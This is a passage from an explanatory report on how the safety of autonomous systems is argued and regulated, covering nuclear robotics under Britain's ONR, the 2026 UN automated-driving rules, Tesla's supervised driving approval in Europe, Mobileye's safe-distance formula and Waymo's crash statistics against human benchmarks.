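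The researchers also want to update the argument while the robot works. A monitor would track confidence in each claim and reopen the claim for review if it fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. They have designed this part but not yet built it.

### Does a safety case confirm what its authors already believe?

The standard objection to safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and people who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this objection in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

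One British example is the Nimrod, a military surveillance aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared and approved the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

Defenders reply that a safety case can include the search for faults. In eliminative argument, the people writing the safety case list reasons why each claim might be false and then try to rule them out. For the claim that the scanner detects every container, the list might include dark paint that reflects little laser light, a pipe above the height of the scan, and dust on the lens. If tests rule out only two, the third stays in the diagram as an open doubt. This helps only with doubts somebody has thought of, so the list should come partly from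 people who did not design the robot.

Another reply is that someone other than its authors judges the case. ONR, for example, says that an independent regulatory team will assess any future application, not the staff who explored the idea with industry. Formal tools add a further check. A model checker reports a counterexample whether or not the authors want one, although they still choose the formula it checks. Defenders can also point out that any method of approval is open to wishful thinking, but a written argument at least lets critics find the assumptions.

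These replies are convincing if the critics have enough time and information, but that condition may be getting harder to meet. A government-commissioned taskforce found in 2025 that British nuclear safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Automatic tools make it easier to produce more pages, which someone still has to read.

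### What Britain's nuclear regulator has said about AI

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets operators decide how to meet them. ONR argues that this suits AI better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up with new technology. In a policy paper announced in ONR (2024), it explained how its approach fits the government's five principles for AI, which include safety, transparency and accountability.

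ONR's most detailed work is the seven-month project behind the 2026 report. Regulators and nuclear companies examined two possible uses of AI, considering only systems that perform one task and stop learning before use. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said this finding is based on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position.

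One proposal uses AI to inspect X-ray-type images of welds. It aims to meet the current industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. Under the formula for clean test records, the system could show this by finding all 29 defects in a test of 29. Real defects are scarce because the welds are usually good. A system that only just met the target would miss one serious defect in ten, and a radiographer would check only a sample of the images it had cleared, so the operator would need other protection against leaks.

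In part of the other proposal, AI picks out particular items of nuclear waste for sorting. It currently detects about 80% of them, while the careful manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place. A gamma detector that does not use AI then checks the items the AI picks out. The detector is a good check in that it measures radiation directly and doesn't rely on the same images. But as described, it checks only the items the AI picks out, so the safety case would also have to explain what happens to those the AI misses.

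Both proposals follow ONR's general principle that the wider system often needs to provide protection if the AI fails. According to ONR's summary of its 2026 research, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. ONR is more optimistic about combining AI with other technology. Adelard recommends starting with systems that have limited control or none before considering full autonomy, and judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases.

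None of these documents permits a site to use an AI system. ONR reported in April 2026 that AI was in only limited operational use at nuclear installations, especially in safety-related functions. ONR is also revising the Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases, and expects the final version in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). It used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the revision, according to its consultation document (ONR, 2026).

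To use Safe-ROS, an operator would need evidence for the missing parts of the argument, including the sensors, the braking and the safe states. Site operators or regulators would also have to accept the model checker and the proof tool before anyone could rely on the tools' results.

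## Driverless cars: what approval rules demand

The World Forum for Harmonisation of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that meets in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. UN officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Vehicle regulators have traditionally prescribed pass-or-fail tests for parts such as brakes and headlamps. The new rules are closer to the approach of Britain's nuclear regulator, which sets goals and leaves the operator to argue that its robot meets them.

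### The UN rules of June 2026

The rules apply to automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and watching of the road while switched on, but not to systems that assist a human driver. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum adopted identical rules in two votes, under two treaties. In the first vote, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a manufacturer with approval from one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, under which countries do not have to accept each other's approvals.

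UN News (2026), the British law firm Shoosmiths and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarise the manufacturer's duties. The last column of the table below adds what an inspector could check.

| Demand | What the manufacturer must do | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and creates no unreasonable risk | The reasoning, since no single figure settles the question |
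| Safety case | Document the argument and evidence that the system can safely perform the whole driving task | Whether each claim has evidence, and how good it is |
| Safety management system | Run audited safety procedures for the system's whole life | Policies, training records and responsibilities |
| Tests | Combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that the simulation is credible | The results, by repeating some of the tests |
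| Monitoring and reporting | Track how vehicles perform in use and report specified occurrences | Whether the reports arrive and match the vehicles' records |
| Data recording | Make the vehicle store safety-relevant data | The data, by reading them out after a drive |

The duties in the lower rows are the easiest to check. Draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the stored data to be readable through an interface that follows a public standard. It would also require the vehicle's display to show when the system was switched on and off, which matters if the driver and the manufacturer disagree after a crash about who was driving. Auditing the management system is also fairly easy, but an audit, like any evidence about process, does not show whether the company's cars detect cyclists at dusk.

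According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, likewise notes that they prescribe no single performance threshold. This approach makes sense because a manufacturer could train its software to pass a fixed list of test scenarios. However, it depends heavily on the competence of whoever reads the safety case.

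Under the 1958 agreement, the authority that approves a car may be in a different country from the one where the car is used. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that accept another country's approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country with few experts can therefore rely on a country with many. However, a weak assessment in one country can also allow cars onto the roads of dozens of others.

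The International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the rules as the beginning of a framework, not the final validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). China told the drafting group that it was preparing a national regulation based on the same text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Britain and the United States

Britain uses almost the same standard but adds a second. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. A vehicle could meet the first standard but fail the second if, for example,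 it drove well but drew passengers away from trains, which are safer still.

The Act also requires an authorised vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, even one that endangers nobody. The 2026 statement is a draft, and the Act requires the minister to consult on the principles and lay them before Parliament. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

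In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates afterwards. The law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which in practice means a test that two laboratories could run with the same result. A maximum stopping distance meets this requirement, but a duty to be as safe as a competent and careful driver does not, nor does a safety case that an official has to find convincing. Process and data requirements would fit more easily, because an inspector can check whether a log exists.

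The United States voted for the UN rules and so agreed to put them through its own procedure for adopting regulations, but it can still reject or change them. The government announced a rulemaking on automated vehicles in July 2026. The announcement does not bind manufacturers, because federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing a final rule.

### "Keep a safe distance" as a formula

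Some of what a careful driver does can be written as precisely as an American standard would require. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best known gives the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

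If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols, with values for an example, are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars: both 20 metres per second (72 km/h)
- ρ, the rear car's reaction time: 0.5 seconds
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate before it reacts: 2 m/s²
- b, the least braking the rear car will then apply: 4 m/s²
- B, the hardest the front car might brake: 8 m/s²

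The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car starts to accelerate. During its reaction time the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The two-second rule that British learner drivers memorise gives a similar gap of 40 metres at this speed.

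If the rear car keeps this gap and responds as described, it will not run into the car ahead. The proof takes a few lines of school physics, and it covers every pattern of braking by the front car up to 8 m/s². A regulator could also check the rule on recorded drives with a runtime monitor. In the temporal logic used for the video-game car, with times in seconds, the rule is

G(*gap < d* → F[0,0.5] *braking*)

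where *braking* means slowing by at least 4 m/s². A full version would also require the car to keep braking until the gap is safe again.

The guarantee depends on what other drivers do and on the road surface. Many modern cars can brake at close to 10 m/s² on a dry road, and if the front car does so, the safe gap grows to 45.4 metres. If the road is slippery and the rear car can reliably brake at only 2 m/s², the safe gap is 95.5 metres when the front car still has good grip. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops instantly, it has no braking distance, and the rear car needs a gap of 65.4 metres. With a gap of 40.4 metres, the rear car would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h.

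Another driver may also cut in and leave a gap of 15 metres. Under the rules, the rear car must then brake until the gap is safe again, but the driver who cut in is to blame for a collision, hence the "responsibility" in the name. The promise is that the car will not cause a crash. Passengers may want the stronger promise that it will not be in one, but no manufacturer can make that promise for a car on a public road.

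The formula also takes the gap and both speeds as known, so using it requires separate evidence about the sensors. Somebody has to choose the values of a, b and B, too. A manufacturer could assume that other drivers never brake harder than 5 m/s², which would reduce the gap to 25.4 metres and make the car less annoying in traffic, and the proof would be just as valid. A regulator who wanted to use the formula would therefore have to set these values for each road condition, or at least require manufacturers to publish theirs.

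### Why "competent and careful" resists a formula

A car can keep the correct gaps and still be driven carelessly. Suppose it passes a school gate at 50 km/h as the children come out, with nobody ahead in its lane. The gap formula doesn't apply, but a careful driver would slow down. A careful driver would also slow down for a ball that rolls out between parked cars, or give extra room to a cyclist who looks unsteady. Nobody can list every such situation. Mobileye's rules include one about caution where visibility is poor, but applying it requires assumptions about who might be hidden and how fast they might move.

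British courts already judge dangerous driving by how far it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can manage with such a vague standard because it considers a single event afterwards, with the facts available. An approval authority has to apply the standard in advance to every drive the vehicle will ever make.

Engineers can model a careful driver in narrow situations. An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, and it includes a model of how a driver responds when another car cuts in. The modelled driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving the risk and brakes at up to 0.774 g. An automated car should avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. An inspector can check this in thousands of simulated cut-ins, but the model doesn't cover other situations, such as driving past a school gate.

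Another approach is to compare the system's crash rate with that of human drivers, but the result depends on which drivers are included. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause 2 injury crashes per million kilometres. Drunk, tired and distracted drivers cause 40% of these crashes while driving 5% of the distance. The remaining drivers cause 1.2 crashes over 950,000 kilometres, or about 1.26 per million. A system with 1.6 injury crashes per million kilometres would be safer than the average for all drivers but less safe than the average for sober, alert and attentive ones.

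The UN's draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve, but they have to explain their method. They may use a model driver, data about real drivers, rules of behaviour or a combination. The guidance does not rank these approaches, although it states that manufacturers should select and interpret human crash data appropriately. This flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows which method predicts safety best. But two authorities could approve very different levels of safety under the same guidance, and outsiders could not tell without access to the manufacturers' explanations.

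### Tesla's Dutch approval

The UN rules do not cover cars that need a supervising driver, but in 2026 European regulators spent months arguing over evidence for one such system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, in towns and on motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 and emphasised that a car with this system is not self-driving.

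Tesla's FSD does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, so Tesla used the EU's Article 39 procedure for new technology. Under this procedure, one country grants provisional approval if it finds the system as safe as the rules intend. Other countries may recognise that approval, and a committee of all 27 member states eventually votes on it.

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for the application, lists five exemptions the company requested. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself and stop asking for hands on the wheel, on motorways and on other roads, as long as it can monitor the driver visually. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even if it had just warned the driver to pay attention. The other two concern faster cornering and speeds above the limit.

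Tesla argues that the existing rules suit programs with explicit instructions, while FSD is a neural network that learned to imitate good human driving. The company also objects to judging the network's manoeuvres alone, because it believes safety comes from the whole arrangement, including the monitored driver. It reports 793,000 miles of test driving in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance, and more than 230,000 tests of individual situations in six cities without a safety-critical event. Its reported pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests is 98.9%, so about 77 were not passed.

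RDW gives its reasons in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The regulator examined the system for more than 18 months, with over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. It compared European test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review the statistics. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres using the system "without any relevant incidents". RDW now requires safety reports every month instead of every year.

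This is a serious assessment, but the evidence has limits. By the 3/p rule, 24 million kilometres without an incident support a rate below one per 8 million kilometres, and the strength of that claim depends on what counts as "relevant". The distance is also only about 600 kilometres per car, and drivers may watch a new system closely over that distance but less closely after a year. Similarly, the trained drivers in the test cars probably supervise better than an owner on the way home from work.

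RDW's conclusion also changed. In April it described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver. In June it wrote "at least as safe as", a weaker claim that is easier to support.

### Sweden's objection to speeding

The Swedish Transport Administration objected that FSD could exceed the speed limit, which is much easier to check than whether it drives carefully. In Europe, FSD had two functions that made this possible. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* explains that "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts to the surrounding traffic, while "Speed Offset" lets the driver choose a margin of up to 50% above the limit.

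In June 2026 the Swedish agency warned that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation. According to GoAuto (2026), the agency wanted Tesla to remove the feature and recommended a vote against approval if Tesla did not. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, went further and called for the rejection of both functions.

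Denmark and Estonia had already accepted the Dutch approval. According to Just Auto, a Danish official said that drivers remain fully responsible for obeying speed limits, and an Estonian official gave the driver's responsibility as the reason for approval despite concerns about speeding. That responsibility determines who pays the fine, but it is a weaker argument for safety, because a pedestrian faces the same risk whoever is responsible. In a 50 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 75 km/h. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 27 metres from 75 km/h, not counting reaction time.

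Tesla argued in its defence that the car matches the traffic. The study used 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the car exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. The argument has some force on a motorway, where a car moving much more slowly than the rest can cause dangerous overtaking. But the study measured whether the car fitted in with other drivers, not whether it kept to the law. If most cars near a school are speeding, a car could do well by this measure and still endanger children.

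On 3 November the Dutch regulator RDW approved a cut from 50% to 10% in the maximum margin above the speed limit that drivers can set in Tesla's FSD (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the margin returns to zero each time the car starts and that the other speed functions are off by default. In a 50 km/h zone the driver can now set the car to at most 55 km/h, and at that speed it needs about 15 metres to stop. Regulators could settle this dispute quickly because everyone could see what the system did and agree on a number.

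### Who can see the evidence

The dispute over the safety data has been harder to settle. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its safety file to remain confidential. RDW says that it cannot always release the substance of an approval because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during the process, but that it aims to be as transparent as the law allows.

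Secrecy is useful because a company that expects its competitors to read everything may tell the regulator less, and because the full file could reveal how its software works. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that other countries have to decide based on claims they cannot examine. In a model letter to ministers, ETSC wrote that no public evidence supported RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety. It cited independent research that found no evidence that this kind of assistance improves safety beyond what the crash-avoidance equipment already required by EU law achieves.

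Tesla's dashboard compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have such equipment, and shows lower collision rates for FSD on every class of road. Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. A reader who has only the summary rates cannot correct for any of these factors.

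Much of Tesla's evidence comes from North America, including nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable, so American experience doesn't carry over to Europe. US authorities have been investigating how the American version handles red lights and whether it warns drivers when it should. After footage showed 43 drivers asleep, a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. If the versions are too different for these concerns to count against the European system, the American mileage is also weak evidence that the European system is safe.

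Tesla supports its request to continue manoeuvres after a warning by reporting that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of an attention warning. That is still about 13 million, and the cars used the North American driver monitoring system. RDW based its judgement of safety largely on strict monitoring, so the most useful figure would be how often European owners miss a hazard that the European system also misses.

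According to ETSC, Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW denied that Tesla's data had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). In its June explanation, RDW stressed that it had checked the data itself. RDW may well be right, but outsiders have to take its word for it, and so, to some extent, do the authorities in other countries. In May, emails obtained for Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) showed that some of these authorities doubted the claimed safety benefits.

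Regulators could publish the number of kilometres driven on each type of road, the definition and count of every kind of incident, the number of times drivers had to intervene, and the reasons for excluding any data. None of this would expose the software to competitors. The British Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, but this does not require the regulator to publish what it receives.

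Independent crash investigation would also help. The US National Transportation Safety Board examines crashes involving driver assistance and publishes its findings. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent, and calls for the EU vote to be delayed until the questions raised by American authorities have been answered in public.

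### The European vote

The EU decision needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the population. Twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, most recently Italy, but most of them are small. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland, which had raised concerns of its own, recognised the approval on 10 November.

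*Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026) reports that Germany agreed in October to support Tesla's system if the company limited the speed margin to 10% and dropped the name "Full Self-Driving". Critics had long argued that the name misleads drivers about what the car can do. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system also warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

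The committee is due to consider a draft decision on 15 December 2026. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that a letter from the European Commission indicates that everyone involved still considers some technical changes necessary before an EU-wide approval. On 4 December the French transport minister announced that France, previously one of the most vocal doubters, would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. If the committee approves the draft, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. If it rejects the draft, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

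Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts in April that the company would next seek European approval for driverless taxis. These taxis would come under the new UN rules, and a regulator could no longer answer questions about speeding or missed hazards by saying that the driver is responsible.

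## Robotaxi fleets: what miles driven can show

Robotaxis already carry paying passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel, so regulators there can study crash records as well as safety cases. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how long such a record has to be in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 3/p rule for clean test records and a human death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a fleet has to drive

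3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years.

A commercial fleet accumulates miles much faster. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total was just over 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. Other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) therefore had to limit its comparison with human drivers to Waymo. Its authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research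 body funded by American insurers.

### Deaths: still too few miles

Passing 275 million miles would settle the question only if nobody had died. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, at a San Francisco traffic light and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but these comparisons count every crash. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

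The result also depends on which human death rate one uses. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, but that includes freeways and country roads. On non-freeway roads in four urban areas where Waymo operates, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Against that rate, a fleet would need only 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 215 million with one.

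Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, so it does not report them separately. But its published figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If only one of Waymo's three was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had less than a 2% chance of so few fatal crashes. If all three were, the chance would be about 15%, and the record would be only weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

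### Injuries: a much larger sample

Injury crashes are common enough to allow a clear comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The counts and ranges below are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
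|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row may be slightly too favourable, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it has obtained the police report.

The gains differ by type of crash. Waymo's vehicles were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. The gain was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and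 the Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

### Building the human benchmark

No database lists the crashes that human drivers would have had on Waymo's routes, so Waymo estimates the number in five steps:

1. Take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles, and remove freeways from both the crashes and the miles.
3. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the comparable figure.
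4. Give each small area of a city a weight that matches Waymo's share of miles there.
5. For injury crashes, divide the result by 0.68, because the federal regulator, NHTSA, estimates that drivers do not report 32% of them to the police.

Excluding freeway driving raises the human crash rate because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose drivers have 100 crashes in 50 million miles, and 20 of those crashes and 20 million of those miles are on freeways. The overall rate is 2 crashes per million miles, but the rate on other roads is 80 crashes in 30 million miles, or about 2.7 per million.

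The weighting by area can matter even more. If a city has 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5. If the fleet has 1 crash per million miles, its rate is 67% below the city's average but 80% below the average weighted by where the fleet drives.

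The table below compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with three versions of the human rate.

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| IIHS rate for whole urban areas, without freeways or other adjustments | 1.49 | 55% |

The last comparison is unfair to Waymo, which must report every alleged injury, while the human figure includes only those reported to the police. Even so, Waymo's rate is less than half the human rate. The airbag result is the same 82% and needs no correction for unreported crashes. The benchmark therefore strongly affects the size of Waymo's advantage but is very unlikely to account for all of it.

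In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes depends strongly on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27 for a wider area that includes Oakland. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9, and using that as the benchmark would lower Waymo's reduction from 90% to 64%. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth, since its cars drive mostly in the dense city, but a regulator should look at both. Waymo's own crash rates are fairly similar across cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so most of the difference between cities in its published reductions comes from the human benchmarks.

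Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers still don't correct for some differences. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage data are annual averages, so they can't be used to match the hours at which robotaxis and people drive.

### What independent researchers and insurers found

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi total, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total. They read the description of each crash that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Two of the three authors had to agree. Of Waymo's 372 crashes without a driver in the car, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted all 64.

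Over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32, based on 14 crashes.

The comparison depends heavily on which crashes are judged reportable. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But many of those crashes were scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, which is hard to believe.

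They also point out that the injury figures are biased because fewer people could be hurt in the 31 of 64 crashes where the Waymo was empty. This bias cannot explain the airbag results, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

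The evidence on injuries is strong because three methods with different weaknesses all show Waymo's cars doing better than human drivers. The methods are not fully independent, since Waymo took part in the insurance study and supplied the mileage for the IIHS study. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

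The comparison is also with actual drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, rather than with the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules. Waymo uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in its simulations, but it cannot calculate such a driver's real crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### New software and new cities

A fleet's record combines results from every software release it has used. Waymo pools its releases because smaller samples would give less certain results. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so after four weeks it would have had about 22 such crashes instead of 11, but the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Comparing the latest month with earlier ones would have a good chance of revealing the change, so regulators should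 ask for figures by release as well as totals.

Even monthly figures would not quickly show whether a new release had changed the rate of the worst crashes. Waymo has had about one serious or fatal crash per 90 million miles, or one every five months at the present pace. If a new release doubled that rate, the fleet might drive for a year before anyone could tell. Assurance for a new release therefore has to come mainly from work done before it is deployed. Waymo accepts this, and says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is ready and the crash record to check later whether that process works.

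New cities raise a similar problem. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo's figures showed 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than its benchmark. An early result from so few miles, good or bad, is too uncertain to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers in a new city.

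Insurers have a standard way to handle such small samples, called credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × (rate in the new city) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere)

Z starts near 0 and approaches 1 as miles accumulate. With Z at 0.1, the early Austin estimate would have been 0.1 × 3.60 + 0.9 × 1.26, or about 1.5 crashes per million miles. This weighting is reasonable if the new city resembles the old ones. But none of the five cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so their record provides little evidence about safety in a Minneapolis winter. Waymo now operates in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and ten of them are not yet in its published comparison.

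### Faults that every car shares

Robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas a road sign that one human driver misunderstands may be clear to others. If a confusing situation comes up once in a million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will get it wrong about four times a week until somebody changes the software. Such a fault may not appear in crash statistics.

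Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo reported no collisions, so the fault did not raise its crash rate. The company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

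That is weaker evidence than it seems. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet has driven about 200 million miles since the fix, probably more than in all the years before. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the rate had dropped, although the fault clearly did not go away.

A specific guarantee would have caught it sooner than any average:

G(*stop arm out* → ¬*passing*)

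Engineers can test this rule in simulation and on closed roads before each release, and a runtime monitor can check it on every recorded drive. To support a claim that the car breaks the rule in fewer than one in a thousand encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. As with the unmanned aircraft, perception needs separate evidence. Many American school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and their footage would not depend on the robotaxi's sensors.

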